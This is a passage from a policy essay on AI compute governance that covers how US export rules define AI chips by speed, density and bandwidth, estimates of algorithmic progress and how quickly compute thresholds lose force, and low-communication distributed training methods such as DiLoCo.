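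The interconnect condition made sense because a fast chip with a slow connection is less useful for large training runs, but the connection was also the easiest feature to cut. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered the H800, an H100 with its connection reduced from 900 to 400. Both kept their full speed at AI arithmetic. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s, and its engineers arranged the work so that the slower connections had little effect.

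An interconnect test misses any fast chip whose maker reduces its interconnect bandwidth. On its own, the test would also cover the chips inside network switches, which only move data.

A speed test can also cover too much if its threshold is too low. The 2022 rule had a second tier, with much lighter controls, that began at 8 trillion operations per second, whatever the bit length. Apple rated the AI module in its phone chip of that year at 17 trillion. In 2023, BIS made items in that tier eligible for an existing exception for consumer communication devices.

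### Performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition, so a chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence regardless of its interconnect speed. This brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls.

A speed line alone would have invited buyers to replace one large chip with several small ones. BIS wanted to prevent that, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), an article on a site that republishes law firms' briefings. It therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A second briefing, Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023), gives the numbers:

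| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Main (3A090.a) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Main (3A090.a) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

An H100 has an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its density is 19.5. If Nvidia cut the design into quarters, each would have a TPP of only 3,960 but the same density, so it would still fall in the main category. If Nvidia cut it into tenths, the pieces would not be covered, because each would have a TPP of 1,584, just under the floor of 1,600. The buyer would have to house and connect ten times as many chips.

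The density test catches small, efficient chips. Nvidia's L4, a low-power card for running models and processing video, has a TPP of about 1,940 on less than 300 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 6.6. L4s are unsuitable for training a leading model, so including them would be a mistake if the regime is aimed at large training runs. It might make sense to include them if the regime also covers inference.

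The test misses large chips that are slow for their size. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, has the same area as an H100 but only 15% of its speed. With a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, it falls just below both lines of the lower category. It was close to the fastest one-piece chip that the rule didn't cover. The machines that print chips can't make a single piece of silicon much larger than 858 square millimetres, and at that size a TPP of 2,400 already means a density of 2.8, well above the 1.6 at which the lower category begins.

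### Memory and the H20

Nvidia gave up speed in the H20 but not memory, and for inference memory often matters more. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a model's chips have to read all the internal numbers that the model uses for it. If one chip serves one user, then roughly

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth / size of the model in memory

A model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. A chip serving one user must read all of it from memory for each token, so memory bandwidth limits an H20 to 57 tokens per second and an H100 to about 48. An H20 can therefore be worth 1.2 H100s for this task, though its total processing performance (TPP) is only 0.15 of an H100's. The H100's faster arithmetic matters more when a chip serves many users at once, because the chip can then use each parameter several times after reading it. Chips like the H20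 also suit reasoning training, which involves a great deal of inference.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to Nvidia's filing to investors, the requirement also applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or both. The government had dropped interconnect bandwidth as a criterion 18 months earlier. It now brought it back and added memory bandwidth, but did so in a letter to Nvidia without putting a new number in the published rules. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on stock and orders. That summer the government agreed to grant licences.

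Memory bandwidth identifies good inference chips that TPP misses, but it distinguishes poorly between other chips. The A100 reads its memory at 2.0 terabytes per second and the RTX 5090 at 1.8, so only a threshold between those figures would cover the A100 but not the RTX 5090. A bandwidth threshold would also cover some processors built for scientific computing, which need fast memory for reasons unrelated to AI.

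Memory size has a different weakness, because a maker can attach more or less memory to the same processor. Nvidia sold the A100 with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. A threshold of 80 gigabytes would have missed the smaller version but covered Apple's Mac Studio, a desktop computer sold with up to 512 gigabytes shared between its processors. MIRI's 1,280-gigabyte limit avoids part of this problem because it applies to the total memory of a cluster.

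### The rules in late 2026

US controls are still based on the 2023 categories, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has added other tests. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed officials to consider some license applications for sales to China case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The bandwidth limit affects how officials judge an application, not whether the exporter must submit one.

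The limits allow Nvidia's H200, which is as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. It also reports that total shipments to China are capped at half of the equivalent shipments to US users, which some researchers think would still allow just under a million H200s.

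The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres adds up TPP across chips. For Chinese and other restricted customers, it is triggered above 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or 325 TPU v7s. The count includes digitally linked sites that share resources or balance work between them, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

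Such a quota doesn't count memory. The same total would equal about 5,070 chips with the H20's speed. If those chips also had the H20's memory, their combined memory bandwidth would be eight times that of the 760 H100s.

Coverage under the November rule also depends on use. The rule can exempt computing power that a customer uses only for a commercial recommender system, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop, if someone files the necessary notice with BIS. The exemption covers a large and fairly harmless use of AI chips, but officials then have to know what the chips are used for.

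### Gaming processors

Lawmakers can try to separate gaming processors from AI chips by asking what the maker designed or marketed them for. Below a TPP of 4,800, the 2023 rule covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. Chips above this threshold fall into the same category whatever their purpose. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming processor was above it, with a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia sold a slower version in China with a TPP of about 4,700. BIS also let exporters of some fast gaming chips and lower-category chips notify it in advance instead of applying for a licence. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) calls these chips a "gray zone".

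A test based on how a chip is marketed works reasonably well for a large public company. Its brochures are on record, and Nvidia's software licence forbids most use of its gaming processors in data centres. But the test depends on the use the seller intended, which buyers can ignore. It would also miss a powerful chip that a less scrupulous company sold as a gaming product, and include a data-centre card that only converts video.

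The match between 100 high-end gaming processors and 33 H100s, which Baker and colleagues use to argue for a high threshold, is a count of 8-bit operations per second. It fits the RTX 4090, and on published specifications the two groups are close in memory as well:

| | 100 RTX 4090s | 33 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 6.6 x 10^16 | 6.5 x 10^16 |
| Total memory | 2,400 GB | 2,640 GB |
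| Total memory bandwidth | 101 TB/s | 111 TB/s |
| Total interconnect bandwidth | 6.4 TB/s | 30 TB/s |
| Power for the processors | 45 kW | 23 kW |

The gaming processors were also much cheaper. At the 2022 list price of $1,599, 100 RTX 4090s would cost about $160,000, against roughly $1 million for the H100s at mid-2025 prices. Their main drawback is a slower connection. An RTX 4090 can exchange about 64 gigabytes per second with the rest of the computer, a fourteenth of what an H100 can exchange with its neighbours. This is a serious handicap for training a large model but a small one for running many copies of a model that fits on one or two cards. With RTX 5090s instead, 100 cards match more H100s, about 42.

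How much this matters depends on the size of cluster a regime is meant to detect. Matching 5,000 H100s would take about 15,000 RTX 4090s, and a purchase that large would be hard to pass off as personal use. But 38 RTX 5090s are enough to exceed MIRI's limit of 16 H100s. A registry of every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more would also include the home computers of many people who own one of these cards and will never train a model.

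### Inference chips, general processors and old factories

Some companies make chips only for inference. Groq, an American start-up, put no high-bandwidth memory in its first one. The chip has 0.23 gigabytes of very fast memory on the processor itself, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs at least 300 chips even at 8 bits per parameter. A test based on memory size would not cover it. Its TPP is about 6,000, so it ranks above an A100 on a speed test, although it is a poor choice for training. Regulators who care only about large training runs could exempt such chips, but they would then have no record of hardware that can serve a dangerous model to thousands of users.

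General-purpose processors increasingly include AI modules. Microsoft set a minimum of 40 trillion operations per second for the module in one class of laptops, which at 8 bits is a TPP of 320, far below any threshold in the US rules. Server processors come closer to the thresholds. A 60-core Intel processor from 2023 has a TPP of about 1,870 at its base clock speed, above the floor of 1,600. The density test correctly excludes it, because its silicon covers about 1,570 square millimetres and its density is therefore only 1.2. Both figures rise at higher clock speeds, so a rule has to state which speed counts.

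AMD's MI300A combines a general processor and an AI-capable graphics processor in one package, and a US weapons laboratory uses more than 40,000 of them to simulate nuclear explosions. No hardware test can exclude that machine while including an AI cluster built from the same chip. Baker and colleagues suggest that, after registration, the owner could move such non-AI work to other processors or redo it with a neural network so that inspectors can check it like any other AI task. They also suggest that inspectors could classify the work from its code or from how data move between the chips.

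A test written for the latest chips could miss useful ones made with older manufacturing processes. Engineers name each generation of manufacturing, or node, by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations. Nvidia's V100, made on a 12-nanometre process, has a TPP of 2,000 and a density of about 2.5, so it falls outside both 2023 categories. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on V100s. At 40% utilisation, about 2,300 of them could perform 10^24 operations in 100 days, reaching the threshold where MIRI's proposed ban begins.

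The node can also serve as a test. A chip factory may not know what a finished chip will do, especially if another company packages several pieces together. Under a rule that took effect in January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) therefore presumes that a logic chip made on a node of about 16 nanometres or newer is a data-centre AI chip in the main category, until someone shows otherwise. One way is to show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

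This is a good way to catch AI chips whose designers lie about them. But phones and cars also contain chips made at these nodes, so it initially catches a great many harmless chips and depends on a quick way to release them. MIRI's draft treaty goes back further, to 28 nanometres, but covers only chips that are specialised for AI or could effectively be repurposed for it.

### A number, a list or a body that decides

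A fixed numerical test lets everyone know in advance which chips are covered, and it applies even to chips from companies that regulators have never heard of. But it also lets chip makers design chips that fall just outside it. The A800 appeared about a month after the 2022 test was introduced, and BIS took a year to replace that test. The H20 fell outside the 2023 test, and the government took 18 months to respond.

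Numerical criteria can also be hard to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes comments on the 2022 rule. One commenter complained that only a few experts could understand the rule. Another estimated that it affected tens of millions of components, programs and other items, each of which would need some analysis. BIS rejected the first complaint but simplified the calculation. It also replaced a catch-all for any other product that met the performance figures with explicit entries in nine product categories.

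Listing chips by name leaves less room for design tricks and for doubt about which chips are covered. The H20 requirement partly took this approach, naming one chip and then adding others with similar bandwidth. A list suits chips already in circulation, because inspectors can match a model name and a serial number without measuring anything. But someone has to know that a chip exists before listing it, so a list would miss chips that a government builds in secret.

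BIS's factory rule avoids this by listing trusted designers instead of suspicious chips, so controls apply to unknown companies by default. This burdens honest companies that are not yet on the list. *Controls In The Cloud*, by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), warns that advanced-chip designers based in some countries, notably Israel, face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Approval also takes time. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed a deadline in the scheme four days before it was due.

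The third option is a body with the power to change the definition. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinate export controls, has done this for computers. In December 2005 its members agreed to replace their formula for computer performance with one that counts weighted trillions of floating-point operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) brought the change into US law the following April. Such a body can correct a measure that has stopped working, and its members all apply the same measure.

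Updating controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement can also be slow. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finished putting Wassenaar's December 2021 decisions into US rules in early 2023. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block changes. BIS can act much faster alone, and in 2022 it skipped the usual public consultation, arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile what they needed. An international inspectorate could not easily change its rules without warning its own members.

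The three methods work better together. A regime could cover any chip that exceeds a threshold for either TPP or memory bandwidth, which would have covered the H20 from the start. A list could then exempt harmless products and add chips that fall below both thresholds. A technical body with emergency powers like those in MIRI's draft could adjust the thresholds as chips change.

Gaming processors would still be a problem, but a cluster threshold offers a solution. The law can exempt cards in private homes and count them only once an owner has dozens or hundreds in one place. Under a registry of individual chips, regulators have to decide whether to cover each card when it is sold, before anyone knows how many the buyer will end up with.

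## How fast algorithmic progress lowers the compute needed

Even with a perfect definition of an AI chip, people will be able to do more with the same unmonitored hardware over time, because researchers keep finding better ways to train models. The owner of the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered may be able to train a much better model on them in five years than today.

### How researchers measure it

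Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If a model took 9 x 10^24 operations to train and an equally good one took 3 x 10^24 a year later, progress was 3x a year. This measure includes gains from better training data, because researchers can rarely separate them from gains from better methods.

In an early study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend on the chosen level of performance. Better methods seem to have contributed little at an easy level, because old methods can reach it with a little extra compute. They get nearly all the credit at a hard level,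 which old methods might have needed impossible amounts of compute to reach.

Later studies of language models use two approaches. Some track the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of performance, and measure how fast it falls over time. Others fit an equation that relates performance to compute and time. Both require data on how much compute each model took, which many developers keep secret.

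### Three estimates

The standard figure of 3x a year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores for how well each predicted the next piece of text in standard collections. They started from a scaling law:

prediction error = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the data. In the model, N and D also grow with time, as if better methods made each parameter and each page of text count for more every year. The growth rates that best fitted the scores implied that the compute needed had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

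Halving the compute needed every 8.4 months is equivalent to a 2.7x reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x. The study covers only pre-training and ends in 2023, so its result is best treated as a historical estimate.

A newer estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers that Google DeepMind paid for. They combined 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of capability, then assumed that

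capability = k x ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained in the same way, in three generations of its Llama series. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

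The value of k is based on only 12 models, and the result is very sensitive to it. The first two Llama generations imply algorithmic progress of 5x and 4x a year, but Llama 3.1 implies about 20x. The full range is 1x (no progress) to 50x.

The highest estimate comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher studied models released from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute figures and an index that averages ten benchmarks. At each of 12 levels on the index, he fitted a line through the models that had set a new record for low training compute. Across the levels, the median decline in compute was 16x a year. An average weighted toward the levels he trusted most was 57x, which he rounds to 60x.

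Each of these lines is based on only two to eight models, and their slopes range from 2x to about 30,000x a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less compute, but training methods don't improve that much in a week. When a reader objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were driving the results, Scher removed both, and the weighted average fell to 44x while the median stayed at 16x.

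| Estimate | Data | Fall in compute needed per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Models from 2012 to 2023, pre-training only | 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, without distilled ones | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Scher (2025) | Models from 2023 to 2025, including distilled ones | 16x (median) or 60x (weighted average) | 2x to 200x, around an overall guess of 20x |

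Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these and other estimates. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 study, gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, and says this guess might change from day to day. The evidence is good enough to support a rate of several times a year, but not to settle on a single number.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap comes from measuring different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to do something a model can already do. Frontier progress is how much the leading models improve through better methods rather than more compute. Scher measures catch-up progress, which he expects may be faster because followers know the goal is achievable, can often read how the leader reached it, and can train on the leading model's output.

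Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how fast the training compute needed for a given level of performance can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40x a year. But some of the compute has moved from training to inference, because the newer model reasons at length before it answers and takes more compute to run as it produces much more text.

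A regulator who wants to keep covering a known dangerous capability needs the catch-up rate, because the danger spreads when other developers reproduce that capability. The rate depends on what those developers can copy. If they rely on distillation, somebody has to train the larger model first, so a treaty that stopped all large runs would leave them without better models to distill. A secret project could still catch up quickly with the best models already published. To go further, it would need its own methods, and the lower estimates of algorithmic progress are probably a better guide.

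The estimates also differ because gains may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared how small models trained with old and new methods improved with compute. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2023, the results imply that efficiency rose about 3,400-fold over roughly a decade. For runs of 10^16 operations, the gain may have been only 20-fold. Most of the larger gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Transformers improve faster as compute grows, so their advantage is greater in larger runs.

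If this is right, some of the progress that other studies attribute to a steady stream of inventions came from developers using one invention on ever larger runs. It would also be wrong to assume that very small runs will soon match today's large ones. Ho and colleagues warned about this in 2024. Extrapolating their trend gives a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they found no gain even half that size in their data. The evidence on scale is thin, however. Epoch AI notes that the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the results had to be extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

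Better data may explain much of the rest. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so at 10x a year it should be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI doubts that the two designs differ enough to explain a gain that large, and suggests that much of it came from cleaner, more targeted and artificially generated training text. Developers also tune their models to popular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

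Estimates from outside these studies are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, quotes a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It also quotes another study's estimate of about 3x a year, derived from falling prices for AI output after allowing for competition and cheaper hardware.

Critics of the MIRI estimate object more to its method than to its forecast. Scher predicted that the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a September 2025 model, would fall from 3.8 x 10^24 operations to about 1.9 x 10^23 within a year. A reader who considered his method unreliable predicted 3 x 10^23, a 13-fold fall. Under either forecast, matching the model would take far less compute than the treaty's proposed limit of 10^24 operations.

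### How quickly a threshold ages

If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C = C₀ / r^t

operations after t years. The time until it takes only C is therefore

t = ln(C₀ / C) / ln(r)

For a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the threshold in California's law, the estimates give these times:

| Fall in compute needed per year | Years until it takes 10^24 | Years until 16 H100s could do it in one year |
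|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6x | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16x | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60x | 1.1 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers, at which 16 H100s perform about 2 x 10^23 operations in a year.

Even the narrowest estimate leaves a regulator with a lot of uncertainty. Under the 2024 study's confidence interval, the compute needed could take anywhere from 2.5 to 8 years to fall from 10^26 to 10^24. The formula also assumes that r is the same every year and at every scale, which the work on transformers gives reason to doubt. The lower rows are especially uncertain beyond a year or two, because Scher's data cover barely two and a half years.

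Cheaper chips shorten the time further for anyone with a fixed budget. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $126 million in 2024. After 4.2 years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year, the same capability would need a hundredth of the compute. If computing power per dollar also doubled every 2.1 years, as in the estimate they cite, each operation would cost a quarter as much, and reaching that capability would cost about $300,000.

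Laws rarely change as fast as algorithms improve. If a legislature reviews its compute threshold every two years, algorithmic progress of 3x a year will cut the compute needed for a given capability 9-fold between reviews, and progress of 16x a year will cut it 256-fold.

### Raising or lowering the threshold

People who accept these figures still disagree about which way a threshold should move. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that the threshold and the maximum size of an unmonitored cluster both have to come down, because developers will otherwise be able to train a catastrophically dangerous model within the limits. Barnett thinks compute-based rules would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train such a model.

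If MIRI's cluster limit of 16 H100s fell at the same rate as the compute needed, it would reach one H100 in two and a half years with algorithmic progress of 3x a year, and in one year with progress of 16x a year.

Others, including Heim and Koessler, want the threshold to rise with the largest training runs, so that smaller developers stay exempt. The compute used in those runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote.

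A threshold that started at 10^26 operations and rose 4x a year to match the largest training runs would reach 6.4 x 10^27 after three years. If it instead fell 3x a year to match the compute needed for a fixed dangerous capability, it would reach 3.7 x 10^24, about 1,700 times lower.

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown give the best argument for monitoring the largest developers in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). They argue that better methods let more people afford a given level of performance (the "access effect") and let everyone who already has chips do more with them (the "performance effect"). The largest developers have both the new methods and far more compute, so they will usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability. This supports Baker and colleagues' case for overseeing large projects first, to give governments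 time to prepare. The argument is stronger if transformers gain most on large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

However, the lead is temporary. As the table above shows, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would reach the same capability in about four years if algorithmic progress is 3x a year, but in little more than one year if it is 60x. The wait is shorter if the smaller developer keeps buying chips. Four years might be enough to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software, but one year probably isn't. The lead also matters less for some harms than for others. Someone who wants help with a pathogen only needs a model that is good enough, while a company that wants to sell the best model has to stay ahead of its rivals.

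Whether the threshold should rise or fall therefore depends on its purpose. If a law requires developers to test and report on new models, its threshold should rise with the largest training runs, since unknown abilities are most likely to appear there. If a law bans building something known to be dangerous, its threshold has to fall as methods improve. An authority that wants to do both could tie an upper threshold to the largest runs and a lower one to the least compute anyone has used to reproduce the dangerous capability. Better defences would let it reduce the second threshold more slowly, because a capability that people can defend against is less dangerous.

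Each reduction in the compute threshold brings more developers under monitoring. At some point, slowing algorithmic research becomes easier than continuing to lower the threshold to keep up with it.

### Whether limits on chips would slow the research

Researchers need chips to test new methods, so a regime that limited chips might also slow algorithmic progress. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute such research used. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek built into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. The innovations included new model designs, better ways of preparing data, and methods for spreading a training run over many chips.

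For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations used to train every model in the experiments of the paper that introduced it and, where possible, recorded the combined speed of the chips. The transformer, for example, took about 4 x 10^19 operations on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of a single H100. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be checked without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. Testing one method of dividing up a training run, for example, took the equivalent of nearly 500 H100s.

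Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have fitted within various compute limits. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a cap of eight H100s (the result Scher cites). He concludes that compute limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

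The hardware result is weaker than it sounds, because the study's full list gives chip speeds for only 23 of the 36 innovations and for none of the eight from 2024. Thirteen of those 23 fit within eight H100s, and 15 fit within the treaty's 16. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 each took between 6.6 x 10^22 and 3.9 x 10^23 operations. At 40% utilisation, eight H100s would need about eight months for the smallest and nearly four years for the largest. A cap of eight H100s would thus have interfered much more with recent research than with older work.

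Researchers have also been using more compute each year. Among innovations that needed a significant amount, the operations used grew about 2.5-fold a year and the speed of the hardware about twofold. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, and even a cap well above the treaty's would start to hold research back.

The published experiments also leave out failed attempts, later tests at full scale and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Google keep secret. These omissions suggest that a cap would do more damage than the count implies. But researchers with few chips would plan their experiments more carefully, run them for longer and look for ideas that suit small machines. Innovations in post-training, which the study doesn't cover, may also need less compute.

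Limits on training runs would slow this research less than limits on chips. All 36 innovations took less than 10^24 operations, and 24 took less than 10^22, the size at which the draft treaty starts requiring approval, so most of this research could have gone ahead without an inspector seeing it. The treaty therefore restricts research directly, and Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need such restrictions to hold back AI development for more than a few months.

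A simple count also gives every innovation equal weight. The transformer took among the least compute to develop, yet it accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured. A cap on research chips would not have stopped its invention, but a cap on training runs would have kept developers from gaining much from it, because its advantage grows with scale. Limits on large runs may therefore slow measured progress even if researchers remain free to invent. However, Epoch AI reports that models improved during the year before its review without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. A cap on large runs would do little to slow that kind of improvement.

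Restrictions that only partly slowed algorithmic progress would still delay the fall in compute needed. If they cut progress from 3x to 1.5x a year, the compute needed would take 11 years instead of four to fall from 10^26 to 10^24 operations. If they cut it from 16x to 4x, the same fall would take 3.3 years instead of 1.7. But restrictions can only slow progress after they begin to work. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back a training method that thousands of people already know.

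## Whether distributed training removes the need for large clusters

Some new training methods require the same number of operations but allow the chips to be much farther apart. If developers could train a leading model on many small clusters joined by ordinary internet connections, a monitoring regime that covered only large clusters would miss it.

Distributed training has not yet removed the need for large clusters, though large companies have already trained models across several data centres. Networks of small sites have produced respectable models, but their training runs used only about a thousandth of the compute of the largest runs.

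### Why training needs fast links

To spread a training run over several groups of chips, developers usually give each group a full copy of the model. In each step, every group processes a different share of a batch of text and works out how each parameter should change. The groups then average these changes, called gradients, so all the copies are identical before the next step. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update each other several times per second.

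A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so it is as large as the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a 16-bit gradient takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A good business internet connection, at 10 gigabits per second, would take 112 seconds to send it. If computing each training step took ten seconds, the chips would be idle more than 90% of the time.

Home connections are far slower. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each update of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days. The model needed roughly 235,000 updates, so training it at that speed would take about 5,000 years.

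Inside a data centre, the chips that share one copy of a model need even faster links, because they exchange data within every training step. So in most distributed training, each site is still a tightly connected cluster with enough memory for a whole copy of the model.

### How developers reduce the communication

The simplest way to cope with slow connections between sites is to communicate less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, and then the sites average their weights. Researchers call this local SGD, after stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training a model in small steps.

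In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the idea to language models and called the result DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". It works like this:

1. All sites start with the same weights.
2. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, often 30 to 500, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, and the sites average these differences.
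4. The sites use the average to update the shared weights, and start again from there.

If M sites take part, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) x sum over all sites of (old shared weights − site's new weights)

DiLoCo treats Δ as a gradient and adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the direction of earlier ones. This gives a much better model than local SGD, which subtracts Δ from the old shared weights to get the plain average.

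In the example with 70 billion parameters, averaging every 100 steps cuts the transfer time from 112 seconds to about one second per step. The chips would then be busy 90% of the time instead of 8%.

Sites can also send less data each time. They can round each number to fewer bits, or send only the numbers that changed most and save the rest for a later round. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) did both in *Covenant-72B*. Their software sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This took 896 bits, a 146-fold reduction from the 131,072 needed to send all 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each.

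| Method for a 70-billion-parameter model | Data per transfer | Time at 10 gigabits per second | Average per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16 bits | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 112 seconds |
| Every 100 steps, 16 bits | 140 GB | 112 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Every 100 steps, 4 bits | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Every 100 steps, compressed as in Covenant-72B | 1.9 GB | 1.5 seconds | 0.015 seconds |

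Finally, sites can keep computing while they communicate. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, which spreads the traffic more evenly over time. With 24 fragments, each would take under five seconds to send in the example, while the chips could work on the next steps.

### What the experiments have found

All of these methods change the training itself, so the resulting model may be worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by training models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters in the ordinary way and with DiLoCo. In the DiLoCo runs, the sites averaged their updates every 30 steps. The results were then used to predict how larger models would perform.

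The method works better as models grow, at least up to 10 billion parameters. With eight copies of the model, the prediction error was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for the smallest models but 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion parameters. At 10 billion parameters, the error was slightly lower than in ordinary training with two copies and 0.3% higher with four. Both runs used less than a hundredth of the communication that ordinary training uses.

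Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth larger models would need between sites. To keep the chips busy half the time while training a 405-billion-parameter model, ordinary training needed 126.5 gigabits per second, while DiLoCo needed 2 gigabits per second if the sites averaged their updates every 100 steps.

Offsetting even a small increase in prediction error can take a lot of compute. Epoch AI calculates from the same data that going from one site to eight worsens the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 sites would need about six times as many operations as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. This may be too pessimistic for large models, since the penalty for using more sites shrank as models grew, but researchers have not tested DiLoCo with close to 10,000 sites.

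Several groups have trained models over the internet. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s at 14 sites. The sites computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent about eight minutes exchanging updates. The resulting model was weak, scoring 33% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Meta's smaller LLaMA-2-7B scored 42% after training on twice as much text.

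Covenant-72B did much better. Anyone with a suitable server could take part, and at least 70 participants did, though at most 20 contributed to any one round. They computed for 20 minutes at a time, then communicated for only 70 seconds. The model scored 67% on MMLU, slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, a similar-sized model that Meta trained in an ordinary data centre in 2023. It did worse on some other tests, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models also differ in data and methods. Even so, a loose network has matched a leading company's open model from three years earlier on several tests.

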